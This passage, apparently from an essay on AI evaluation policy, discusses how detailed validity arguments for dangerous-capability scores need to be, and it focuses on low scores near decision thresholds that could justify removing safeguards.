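Some validity arguments can be very short. When Anthropic applies safeguards as a precaution because it can't rule out a danger, a better estimate of the model's virology score is unlikely to matter until the company wants to remove them. The argument can also be short when a score only triggers a report that takes so little work that every developer might as well file one. Most of the effort should go into arguments about low scores that would let a developer remove an expensive safeguard, especially scores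 near the point where the decision changes.

The writer could therefore begin by naming the finding that would reverse the decision, such as a second team raising the hacking score from 20% to 50%, so that reviewers know where to look first. If a developer says no finding would stop it from releasing a model without safeguards, the score was not its reason for the release, and the regulator should not lift a duty because of that score.
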